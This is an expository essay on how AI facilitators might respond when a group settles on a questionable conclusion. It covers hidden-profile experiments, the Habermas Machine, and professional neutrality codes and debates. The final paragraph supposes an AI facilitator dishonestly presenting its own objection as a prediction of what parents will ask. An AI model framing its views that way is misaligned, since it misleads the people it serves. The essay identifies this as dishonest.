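# How an AI facilitator should behave when a group converges on a questionable conclusion

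## What facilitators do and how groups agree on wrong answers

A facilitator guides a group's discussion but leaves the decision to the group. Citizens' assemblies, company boards and peace talks have long relied on human facilitators. Since the arrival of large language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, software has begun to do part of this job. An AI facilitator may keep the agenda, sum up what people have said, invite a silent member to speak or, in some designs, give the group information about the question. Sooner or later, a group will agree on something that looks wrong. What the facilitator should do then depends partly on what facilitators are for and partly on how groups come to agree on wrong answers.

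Facilitation has no settled definition, according to *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), a study based on interviews with 22 professional facilitators on six continents. Beacock and Saltz define a facilitator as anyone who helps lead a structured group conversation to a successful outcome. Some facilitators act as pilots and actively steer the conversation. Others see themselves as referees who enforce rules, or as a "container" that holds the group while it deliberates. The conversations also have different purposes. A dialogue between estranged neighbours may aim only to change how they see each other, and a town hall meeting may aim only to collect ideas. A deliberation has to end in a judgement or a decision, so a mistaken agreement does the most harm there. Even in a deliberation, some of the facilitators interviewed step in to keep the group from deciding too quickly.

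### Process and content

The literature divides facilitators' actions into process and content interventions. A process intervention shapes how the group talks. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) lists timekeeping, managing who takes part and helping the group pull its points together, all without the facilitator adding their own judgement. Process interventions also include formal methods such as the nominal group technique, in which members write down their ideas alone before anyone discusses them. A content intervention adds facts, arguments or judgements about the question, such as by recommending an option or bringing in information that nobody has mentioned.

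Suppose a club is choosing a hall for its annual dinner. A facilitator who asks "Could each of you name one drawback of this hall?" is making a process intervention, while one who says "This hall has no step-free entrance" is making a content intervention. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because the wording of a process intervention can carry content. A facilitator who asks for drawbacks of only one hall biases the discussion without stating any facts. Summaries can carry content too, because every summary leaves something out.

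Researchers differ on which interventions count as process and which as content. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a facilitator that could summarise, nudge quiet members, or play devil's advocate, which means arguing against the emerging view whether or not one believes the argument. They classify all three as process interventions because the model had no data on which option was correct. But under the definition above, making a case for another option counts as content, because it is an argument about the question even if the facilitator doesn't know the answer.

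### AI facilitators in 2026

In 1993, Phillips and Phillips wrote that computers could not carry out a facilitator's key functions, such as observing, staying aware of feelings and intervening. Alsobay and colleagues quote the remark to show how far the technology has come. They say one reason for the demand for AI facilitators is that professional meeting facilitators in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, more than most groups can afford.

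Meeting software is the most familiar setting. Microsoft offers an agent called Facilitator in Teams, its video-meeting program. The agent looks for an agenda and asks participants to set goals if it finds none. It also runs a timer, writes notes that everyone can edit, and lists decisions and open questions. Nearly all of this is process, though the agent also searches the web when a participant asks it something. Microsoft plans to give the agent a larger role in content from February 2027, by having it answer participants' factual questions in the meeting chat when nobody else has answered them. In its roadmap entry for the same feature, Microsoft (2026) describes participants accepting an offer of help before the answer appears.

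Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of the company's Claude model that joins a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, and works with everyone there as a single shared assistant. If an optional "ambient" setting is on, it flags information it judges relevant without being asked. Anthropic does not sell it as a facilitator, but with that setting on, it can speak up while a team is debating a decision in the channel.

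Organisers of public deliberations have used automated moderators on a larger scale. The moderator on Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* manages speaking queues and timed agendas in small video discussions, and the platform has been used for national events in Chile, Canada and the United States. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has since launched another platform in Washington, D.C., as The Stanford Daily reported in *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. On this platform, an AI agent writes follow-up questions for participants and drafts a consensus statement, so it helps word what the group agrees on.

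### Facts that stay unspoken

A group can reason sensibly, trust one another and still choose the worse option because of how information is divided among its members. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, whose merits all carry equal weight. Option A has three merits, and all three people know them. Option B has six, but each person knows only two, which the others don't know.

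| | Merits of A | Merits of B | Better option on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 knows | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 2 knows | a1, a2, a3 | b3, b4 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 3 knows | a1, a2, a3 | b5, b6 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| The group knows | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4, b5, b6 | B, by 6 to 3 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. If the three people voted before any discussion, they would all wrongly choose A. Averaging their opinions would not help, since all three err in the same direction.

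Discussion could correct their mistake, but it probably won't. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know (a figure chosen for illustration). Any of the three members might mention a merit of A, so the chance that it comes up is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while a merit of B is known to only one member and has a 30% chance. To change sides, a member must hear at least two of the four merits of B that the others hold, since one would only produce a tie. The chance of that is about 35%, assuming that people speak impartially, but all three arrive supporting A.

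*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) combines both pressures in one model. Discussion favours facts that many members hold, because more people can recall them, and facts that support what members already prefer, partly because people feel they ought to argue for their own choice. To test the model, Stasser and Titus had groups of four university students choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, although the four members together had the complete profile.

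Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information, even though the students knew that their fellow members might have read different things. In the groups where the experimenters had made B the early favourite, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

The finding has broadly held up. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues four decades later, only 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had three-person groups work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. How well the groups decided depended on how much previously unshared information they discussed, and talk about facts that everyone already had made no difference.

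These experiments do not show how often real committees agree on wrong answers, because the experimenters distributed the facts so that every member would start out favouring the wrong option. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes point out in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that incomplete sharing does not always hurt a group, but often does when a hidden profile is present. Stasser and Titus use "best" narrowly to mean the option that the group's combined information supports, and they leave open that more information might support another. Their tasks were also matters of judgement, where no accepted chain of logic lets one member prove the others wrong.

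### Conformity, early agreement and extremes

In seven of the groups with divided information, the best candidate still won. Each of those groups included at least two members who had favoured that candidate from the start. Seven groups is a small sample, but the pattern fits what psychologists know about conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several people, who were working with the experimenter, agree on a wrong answer. Participants went along with the error about a third of the time, although people doing the task alone almost never got it wrong. When a single ally answered correctly, participants conformed much less often.

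People may conform because they take the others' view as evidence, or because they are afraid of standing out. Both look the same to an observer, who sees only a nod or silence. Alsobay and colleagues mention two other causes of silence: social loafing, in which people put in less effort because others will do the work, and a general fear of speaking up. A facilitator who hears no objection has therefore learned little about whether anyone has one.

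Early agreement also tends to stop a group from looking further. Of the 31 groups in the Stasser and Titus experiment that began with at least three of their four members behind one candidate, 30 chose that candidate. When a candidate began with two supporters and two rivals had one each, the candidate with two won 13 times out of 16. Some of these groups had full information, so the early favourite deserved to win. Memory tests suggest that discussion helped the favourite by making familiar reasons more vivid. Members of the groups with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most had read those points beforehand. Agreement reached before a group has weighed the alternatives and the information available to it is called premature consensus.

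In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for a more severe form, in which a close-knit group's wish for unanimity overrides its members' willingness to examine the alternatives carefully. The idea has been very influential, but it came mainly from case studies of American foreign-policy failures, so it is better at describing how some groups failed than at estimating how often similar groups fail.

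Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarization. One explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur, doesn't require social pressure. Suppose there are seven points in favour of a plan and four against. Each of three members knows all four objections but only five of the favourable points, and not quite the same five. Everyone starts mildly in favour. As they talk, each hears two new reasons for the plan and none against it, so all end up more strongly in favour. Here the shift is justified, because the full count is seven to four. The same mechanism misleads a group when its members share a one-sided set of arguments because of who they are or who invited them, and the people who know the missing arguments are absent.

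Discussion does not always drive opinions apart. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares people who took part in two large online deliberations, which together covered 32 countries, with people who only answered the surveys. Among those who deliberated, the spread of opinion narrowed on some issues and widened on others. Deliberation more consistently changed the order of participants from most to least in favour, reshuffling it more than survey-taking alone did on 97% of opinion questions in one event and 93% in the other. These results limit the claim that discussion polarizes people, but they do not refute the narrower effect, the drift of a like-minded group, because they concern the spread of opinion across a large and varied public.

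### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement can also be a good sign. Among the fully informed students in the Stasser and Titus experiment, 67% preferred the best candidate before the discussion and 85% did after it. Talking helped them make better use of facts they all already had.

Another reason to respect a consensus is mathematical and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five agree, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1.

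Those odds fall sharply if the five did not judge independently. Five people who have all read the same misleading brochure provide roughly as much evidence as one person who has read it, and the unanimous trio in the small example all relied on the same three facts. So a facilitator learns more from asking how members reached their view than from counting how many hold it. It also has to account for false alarms, in which it challenges a sound conclusion. If most of a group's agreements are sound, challenging every one will produce mostly false alarms.

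### Five kinds of questionable conclusion

In a hypothetical case, a five-member school committee agrees to buy a reading programme because reading scores rose 20% in a trial. The trial had no comparison group. One member, who has said little, knows that a nearby school dropped the programme. The money would come from the budget for music lessons.

A conclusion is questionable when the facilitator has reason to think it false, badly supported, reached under pressure, or harmful to others. This covers at least five situations, and the committee's decision may involve several at once. The situations differ in how much a facilitator could detect from the discussion alone.

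A conclusion may conflict with something members already know. The quiet member's fact about the nearby school could be an example, but it won't be in the transcript until someone mentions it. Until then, the facilitator can notice only indirect signs, such as that one person has hardly spoken or that nobody has asked whether other schools have tried the programme. These signs are weak, since quiet people often have nothing to add. The fact might also matter little, for instance if the other school dropped the programme because its budget shrank.

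A conclusion may conflict with evidence that nobody in the group has. This would be the case if the committee believed in the programme but a large, well-run study had found that it makes no difference. The facilitator couldn't learn this from the discussion, so it would have to know of the study or look it up. The facilitator's own information may also be out of date, or come from schools quite unlike this one.

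A facilitator can detect bad reasoning from a transcript more easily than other faults. If the members describe the trial, the facilitator can see that they have credited the programme with the whole 20% rise. Children's reading usually improves over a school year anyway, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the rise the programme caused. If the members don't describe the trial, the facilitator can at least notice that nobody has asked how it was run. But a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The lack of a comparison group removes most of the support for the programme, but it isn't evidence that the programme fails.

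Some conclusions harm people outside the group or break the law, and the discussion may reveal only part of the problem. If a member says the money will come from music teaching, the group can see that pupils who take music lessons will lose out and have no say. But the group would have to ask people outside the room how much those pupils would lose, and whether the transfer is lawful could depend on a document no one has mentioned, such as the terms of a gift made for music teaching. Agreement counts for less here than on a question of fact, because five people who lose nothing themselves can all agree without knowing how much others would lose.

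Finally, the facilitator may not share a value judgement. Suppose the committee had sound evidence for the programme, had heard from the music pupils, and still decided that reading matters more. A facilitator that would rank music higher has not found a mistake. Nothing in the transcript can show that the committee's ranking is wrong, even though the ranking is often stated there explicitly. This case is also easy to mistake for one of the others. A facilitator that favours music may find flaws in the reading trial that it would have overlooked in an equally weak trial of music lessons.

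## The view that a facilitator should help the group find a statement it can endorse

On one view, a facilitator's whole job is to help a group find a statement its members will endorse, and it has done well if they endorse it. When a school committee decides whether to value reading above music, no expert can look up the answer, so the members have to find a decision they can accept, and a facilitator can help them put it into words. On this view, the facilitator has the same job when the question is one of fact.

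### Why aim for agreement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that people need to agree before they can act together. They have in mind juries, treaty negotiators and parties to a contract, who must all accept a single text. A school committee that never agrees has in effect decided to keep the old reading lessons.

Common ground can be hard to find even where it exists. In open discussion, some people talk far more than others, some exaggerate to pull the group their way, and some hide their doubts to fit in. Two members may hold nearly the same position without noticing because they describe it differently. A facilitator that reads everyone's private opinion can try many more wordings than the members could in an evening.

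Another argument for this view is that only the members have the authority to say what they accept. A facilitator that defers to them needs no opinion of its own about the reading programme, so it can't talk them out of a sound decision because of its own mistake. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) made this principle explicit in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They intended their model's statements to draw legitimacy from the opinions of the people in the group, whereas some other language models earn trust by citing outside sources that people generally accept as truthful.

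### How the Habermas Machine works

That 2022 model was the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, the best-known system of this kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built the Habermas Machine and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who wrote about the conditions under which people can reason together in public.

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
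2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, reads one member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. It does the same for every member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winning drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
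6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The machine drafts revisions, the members rank those, and each member then says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The members never speak to each other. The procedure copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party alone before proposing something all of them might accept.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that would beat every other draft head to head wins. The method can also break the tie when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

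The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. The reward model learned from those participants' rankings, which the researchers broke into pairs. It gives each draft a score *r* that estimates how much a person with a given opinion will agree with it. The predicted chance that the person prefers draft *s* to draft *t* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s) − r(t))), which is about 73% if *s* scores one point higher.

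### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for those statements being longer. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform an experienced facilitator.

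The round of criticism helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, which is 60 points for a group split four to one. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

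In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their level of agreement did not change. The researchers conclude that mediation did more to reduce disagreement than exposure to other views did. But people in these groups couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment does not compare the machine with a conversation. Human mediators produced similar convergence in the rounds where their statements beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

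A minority could gain influence over a statement while losing supporters. The researchers used the wording to estimate how far each statement leaned towards either side. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the critiques. Overall, opinions still moved towards the majority, which gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

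Finally, the team ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the groups discussed the same nine questions, and their views tended to shift in the same direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts, though a facilitator's summaries can steer a group in ways that are hard to detect.

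The machine ran on Chinchilla, a family of models from 2022, so its drafting skill is weak evidence of what current models can do. Later projects have mostly changed who does the deliberating. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people using such a mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and it gives that work to AI representatives. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated lawmakers whose positions come from real lawmakers' recorded votes. Over many rounds, they rate how well a mediator's drafts represent them, and the draft with the highest average rating wins each round. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters to teach people to find consensus themselves.

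### When the group is wrong

Suppose two school committees write identical opinions about a reading programme that works in one town but not in the other. The Habermas Machine will give both committees the same statement, apart from random variation in the drafts. Its output depends only on the question and what the members write, and it can't check either against the world.

Training may still favor accurate statements indirectly. The drafting model learned general knowledge in its original training, so it may avoid obvious falsehoods. Participants also rated the quality of each argument separately from whether they agreed with it, and both models learned from those ratings. A statement with a glaring gap in its reasoning might therefore score badly. But if a whole committee misses a gap, many raters will probably miss it too. Bakker and colleagues add that people may rate a statement as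 high in quality because they agree with it. They did not train their model for factual accuracy, and they warn that its statements could contain false information.

In the reading case, the procedure has one clear advantage over an open meeting, because the quiet member, who knows that a nearby school dropped the programme, can write that down before hearing anyone else. The other four never see her opinion, so they learn about the nearby school only if a draft mentions it. Suppose the machine considers three drafts and correctly predicts how much each member would agree with each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

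| Draft | Each of the four supporters | Quiet member | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the programme, which raised scores by 20% | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Buy it, but first ask why the nearby school dropped it | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Wait for a trial with a comparison group | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 3 |

The first draft beats each of the others by four votes to one, so the Habermas Machine would choose it. The 2022 model used a different kind of rule, which works on the scores themselves:

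W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s predicted agreement, *n* is the number of members, and α sets how much weight the rule gives the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, and the first draft wins again. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest member's score, and the second draft wins. In their tests, Bakker and colleagues found that changing α made no reliable difference to how members rated the results. The third draft, the only one that deals with the flaw in the trial, loses at every value of α.

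The critique stage would probably help. The quiet member could object that the first draft left out the nearby school, and the revision might then look like the second draft. Asking the other school could save the committee from a mistake. But nobody will raise the trial's lack of a comparison group in a critique if nobody on the committee has noticed it. The final statement may then repeat the 20% figure in better prose than any member would have written. Outside raters judged the machine's statements to be clearer and less illogical than those of the human mediators, and the machine could make a mistaken conclusion read just as well.

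People outside the group have even less protection. The pupils who would lose their music lessons write no opinions, so the reward model makes no predictions for them, and a plan that harms them badly can get a perfect score.

The measures of success don't reveal any of this. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. But groups can just as well converge on a wrong answer. In the Stasser and Titus groups that began by favouring a weaker candidate, more members favoured him after talking, which would count as progress by this measure. Most of the questions put to the Habermas Machine were about public policy and had no agreed right answer, so the results can't show whether groups that converged had moved towards the truth or away from it.

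Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine does no fact-checking and that its output may be ill-informed or harmful if participants' opinions are. They argue that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that the machine should be one part of a larger process that includes other elements, such as expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes the machine as finding common ground among people who are already informed. The team's own citizens' assembly left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, so it did not test the machine in combination with them.

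The designers have since said that they deliberately set aside the quality of information in the original system. They suggest adding an AI "expert on tap" that answers questions from balanced briefing material, or notes in which participants challenge each other's factual claims. Either would help a committee that suspects something is missing, but one that is confident about the 20% figure has little reason to ask. If the assistant volunteers a correction, it has gone beyond helping the members find a statement they can endorse.

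### The critics and the designers' answers

People can endorse the same words and mean different things by them. All five committee members might accept "We will put reading first while protecting the arts", though two expect the music budget to survive and three expect to spend it on reading. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine resolves disagreements or only finds compromise wording that leaves the underlying tensions in place. He points out that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect their opponents more. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

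The experiments partly answer Sætra's worry. Many participants were doing more than politely going along, since in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The designers also cite surveys in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, though they accept that private, written mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person. Nobody asked participants to explain what the agreed statement committed them to, which would have tested the worry more directly.

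A second criticism concerns the values built into the design. In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine makes agreement compulsory, because the procedure always ends with a winning statement and cannot end with the discovery that the members' positions are irreconcilable. He doubts that the process counts as deliberation, since members never answer one another's arguments. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who held that people should enter a discussion open to agreement but may not reach it, and that any result must remain open to challenge. Habermas agreed that they had misunderstood him. He publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), which cites the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

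Palomo Hernández objects that the machine equates fairness with the highest average approval. This criticism fits the 2022 model better than its successor, which uses rankings instead of an average. His main objection still applies to the successor, because the Schulze method also always produces a winner.

Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement", and the designers have since given the example of a statement of what the group agrees on and where it still differs. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that different instructions could make the machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus. New instructions would change the drafts, but the reward model would still favour those that members were likely to approve of. Unless the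 scoring also changed, it could rank a flattering account of the dispute above an accurate one.

### Reporting disagreement as a result

Other designs don't require the group to settle on one text. Pol.is, as *Habermolt* describes it, uses people's votes on statements to group them by opinion and shows the pattern of disagreement. Political theorists have also proposed meta-consensus, a more modest goal than consensus. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) sets out three forms of it: agreement on which values are legitimate, which reasons are credible, or which options are worth considering. The school committee could vote three to two and still agree that reading and music both matter, that a trial without a comparison group proves little, and that the choice is between buying now and running a better trial.

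*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes building some of this into the score. Each draft would be rated on endorsement, coverage of the main clusters of opinion and representation of minorities, with a penalty for "erasure", meaning the omission of objections that someone has flagged as important. Each draft would also need a line naming the conflicts of values that remain. In the table above, the first draft leads the second by only 0.2 on average approval, so even a small penalty for leaving out the nearby school would reverse the result. The same penalty would apply to leaving out a false rumour about that school, because the formula doesn't account for whether an objection is true. Zaghouani presents the scheme as a blueprint for testing and has no results yet.

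Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) designed *KITA AI*, a tool for policymakers, to treat a failure to converge as a finding that deserves an explanation. It simulates a structured debate rather than mediating between people. Language models play the people a policy would affect, each with a social background and a set of values. They make proposals and object to one another's arguments, and any unanswered objection counts as conceded. The program then uses the map of arguments and objections to work out which proposals survive. A final report examines each position using several value systems and measures, including the United Nations' development goals.

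With a design like this, the flaw in the reading trial could matter even if most of the characters wanted to buy the programme. One character could object that the trial had no comparison group, and the objection would stand until another character answered it. A character could also speak for the music pupils, and an optional module can search the internet for evidence that nobody has mentioned. But a language model may give a fluent, false answer to a sound objection. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates reflect the biases of the underlying models, that experts need to interpret the reasoning, and that nobody should treat the output as a consultation with the public. The characters also lack the real members' private knowledge, so the committee would still need its quiet member to mention the nearby school.

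## The view that a facilitator should keep to process

The Habermas Machine is designed to produce a statement that the group will endorse. A facilitator could instead manage only the process, by keeping time, asking for reasons and making sure everyone can speak. It would treat a purchase, a rejection and an admitted deadlock as equally good results. This view rests on procedural neutrality, the rule that a facilitator manages the discussion and takes no side on its substance.

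The case for this rule, like the case for seeking agreement, starts from the members' authority over the decision. The school committee will answer to parents for the money and live with the reading programme, and nobody appointed the facilitator to choose it. The members let the facilitator decide who speaks next and how to sum up, but only so that it can run the meeting. If it uses that position to argue against the purchase, its opinion may carry more weight than a member's, and the members never agreed to that.

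The other main reason is trust. A member who thinks the facilitator is on the other side will be careful about what she tells it, and members who lose an argument to the facilitator may stop accepting its rulings on time and turns. Beacock and Saltz report from their interviews that in polarised settings, trust in the fairness of the process "can make or break a conversation".

### What the professional codes require

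Members of the International Association of Facilitators, a worldwide professional body, promise in its *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004) to practise "stewardship of process and impartiality toward content". Mediators, who help people settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement, have more detailed rules. In the United States, these include the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. Neither code binds software, whose conduct depends on rules its developers write and train into it.

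| | IAF code, for facilitators | Model Standards, for mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Taking sides | "We set aside our personal opinions" | "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" |
| Who decides | "the group's right to make its own choices" | The parties, through "free and informed choices" |
| Influence over results | "vigilant to minimize our influence on group outcomes" | Must not undermine the parties' self-determination, for example to raise settlement rates |
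| Sharing knowledge | Allowed if the group lacks it and must have it, after explaining the change in role | Allowed if the mediator is qualified to give it and can still follow the other standards |
| Withdrawing | No stated duty | Must withdraw if unable to stay impartial. Must take "appropriate steps", which may include ending the mediation, if anyone's conduct jeopardises a proper process. Should do the same if someone is using the mediation to further a crime |

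Neither code gives a facilitator grounds to halt a meeting just because the group has reached a mistaken conclusion. If one committee member threatened the quiet member, a mediator under the Model Standards would have to act, and might have to leave. If the whole committee misread the trial, the mediator's clearest duty would be to point out the value of consulting someone who understands trials, because self-determination requires choices to be informed as well as free.

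The IAF's exception for knowledge rarely applies to a human facilitator, who seldom knows more about reading programmes than a school committee does, but a language model will nearly always have relevant information that the group lacks. How often the exception applies to a model therefore depends on how strictly one reads the condition that the group "must have" the knowledge to be effective. A large study that found no benefit from this programme would qualify on almost any reading, but an interesting article about teaching methods would not. Strict procedural neutrality would rule out mentioning either, so it is stricter than the profession's own code.

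### Susskind, Stulberg and the fairness of outcomes

In 1981, two professors argued in the Vermont Law Review over whether mediators should be accountable for the agreements they help produce. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, the planning professor Lawrence Susskind (1981) examined three American disputes that mediators had settled. One settlement would switch a Massachusetts power station from oil to coal. The public took no direct part in the talks, and Susskind thought the switch might worsen acid rain across the Northeast. Another settlement, over a water project near Denver, risked severe shortages for residents who had been given no chance to choose a representative.

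In labour disputes, people call a mediator successful if both sides are pleased and the bargain holds. Susskind thought this test was too narrow for settlements that affect people who took no part in the negotiations. He argued that environmental mediators "ought to be concerned" about unrepresented groups, gains the parties had overlooked, long-term and spillover effects, precedents, and whether agreements are "just and stable". He accepted that mediators who intervened more forcefully might find it hard to keep the parties' trust.

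Joseph Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that this duty would destroy the mediator's role. He argued that mediators can't speak for absent people because they don't know who those people are or what they would want. To be sure that no better deal existed, a mediator would need forecasts of jobs, taxes, population and much else for every possible settlement. Even a mediator who found the best outcome would have no authority to insist on it, and Stulberg compared granting that power to inviting "philosopher-kings" into citizens' affairs. In his view, if mediation can't protect the public interest in some dispute, people should use a different procedure.

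Stulberg's argument about trust is more concrete. A negotiator may make a demand only because her own side is divided, and be glad to drop it. She can admit this privately to a neutral mediator, who then publicly urges her to drop the demand so that she can give way without losing face. She would be foolish to admit it to a mediator who wanted the other side to win.

The argument from authority succeeds against a mediator who blocks a settlement, but it is much weaker against one who only voices a concern. A facilitator that says "Nobody has asked the pupils who would lose their music lessons" leaves the committee as free to vote as it was before. Susskind wrote that mediators should be concerned about outcomes, but Stulberg mostly answers the stronger claim that they should ensure the right ones.

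The exchange offers little evidence about trust. The mediator in the Denver case was a congressman who had publicly backed one party's position, and the parties settled anyway. Stulberg grants that the intervention seems to have worked but suspects the parties may have kept things from the congressman. Neither professor could compare the result with what a neutral mediator would have achieved.

Stulberg's argument is weaker when it comes to absent people. His mediator presses the parties to think about outsiders, but only those with the leverage to block the agreement. By that test, the committee should consider angry parents but need not consider the eight-year-olds who play the violin. His advice to choose another procedure is sound before a meeting, but it is of little use to a facilitator that discovers the problem an hour into one. After more than twenty years of environmental mediation,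 Susskind still listed it as an open question in *Building Consensus* whether fairness requires proxies for future generations and other interests that are hard to represent. He has also dropped the word "neutral" and, as Stulberg (2012) notes, calls the mediator the "n+1", meaning one more person at a table of *n*.

The exchange applies only partly to committees. A mediated settlement needs every party's agreement, so each party can protect itself by walking out. A committee can outvote a member, which gives its facilitator more reason than a mediator has to look after the minority. Stulberg also did not claim that his rule covered everyone who runs a discussion. He lists the "meeting facilitator", along with parents and police officers, among people who intervene with some power over the outcome, and he accepts that their help may be just as effective as a mediator's.

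### When a neutral party walks out

Stulberg's hardest case is a union and an employer who agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. He would have the mediator press them on whether the policy is lawful, whether the authorities might overturn it, whether it serves their interests, and whether they would accept its principle as a rule for everyone. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw, but Stulberg treats withdrawal as a matter of personal conscience, not as part of the mediator's job.

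An AI facilitator has no private life that it could invoke in the same way. If it stops facilitating, it does so because of its training or instructions, so someone has to decide in advance when it should stop. The group would also lose less if an AI facilitator withdrew than if a respected mediator did, because the mediator takes her reputation with her, while the group can replace the AI with a different program or finish the meeting alone.

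But staying also has a drawback. *A Credo for Facilitators* says that the group "commands ultimate allegiance" but warns against facilitation that lends legitimacy to "done deals". If four members had settled on the reading programme before the meeting, the minutes of a facilitated discussion could make their decision look more carefully examined than it was.

### How much a neutral party may say

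Mediators later argued about neutrality in different terms. In 1994, the law professor Leonard Riskin published a grid that sorts mediators by whether they define the problem narrowly or broadly and whether they are evaluative or facilitative. An evaluative mediator tells the parties what terms would be appropriate, given the law or the customs of their industry. A facilitative mediator helps them communicate so they can work out the terms themselves. Riskin, who returned to the grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003), counted both as mediation because people commonly call both mediation.

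Two of his critics, Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love, answered that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. But experienced mediators said they both evaluated and facilitated, sometimes within the same case. Stulberg (1997), in *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations*, sided with the critics about evaluation. He argued that if an evaluative mediator's only measure of success is whether the parties accept his terms, nobody has grounds to criticise him for bullying them into it. But he also thought the grid made facilitative mediators look too meek.

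In Stulberg's 1981 example, a union asks for five more days of holiday. The mediator meets alone with its negotiators and points out that 21 of the 33 workers already have 33 days off in a work year of 240 days, and that the employer wants time back. He predicts little movement and suggests a trade. By the usual division, this is a content intervention because it includes figures and a proposal. Stulberg considers it neutral because the mediator never says that the union is wrong. *Neutrality in 2020*, a reply that calls his article foundational, questions whether mediators today understand neutrality as he intended.

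An AI facilitator could use the same technique and tell the committee, "Parents will probably ask how you know that the programme caused the 20% rise." This would be useful, but if the facilitator doesn't expect parents to ask, it is dishonestly presenting its own objection as a prediction.

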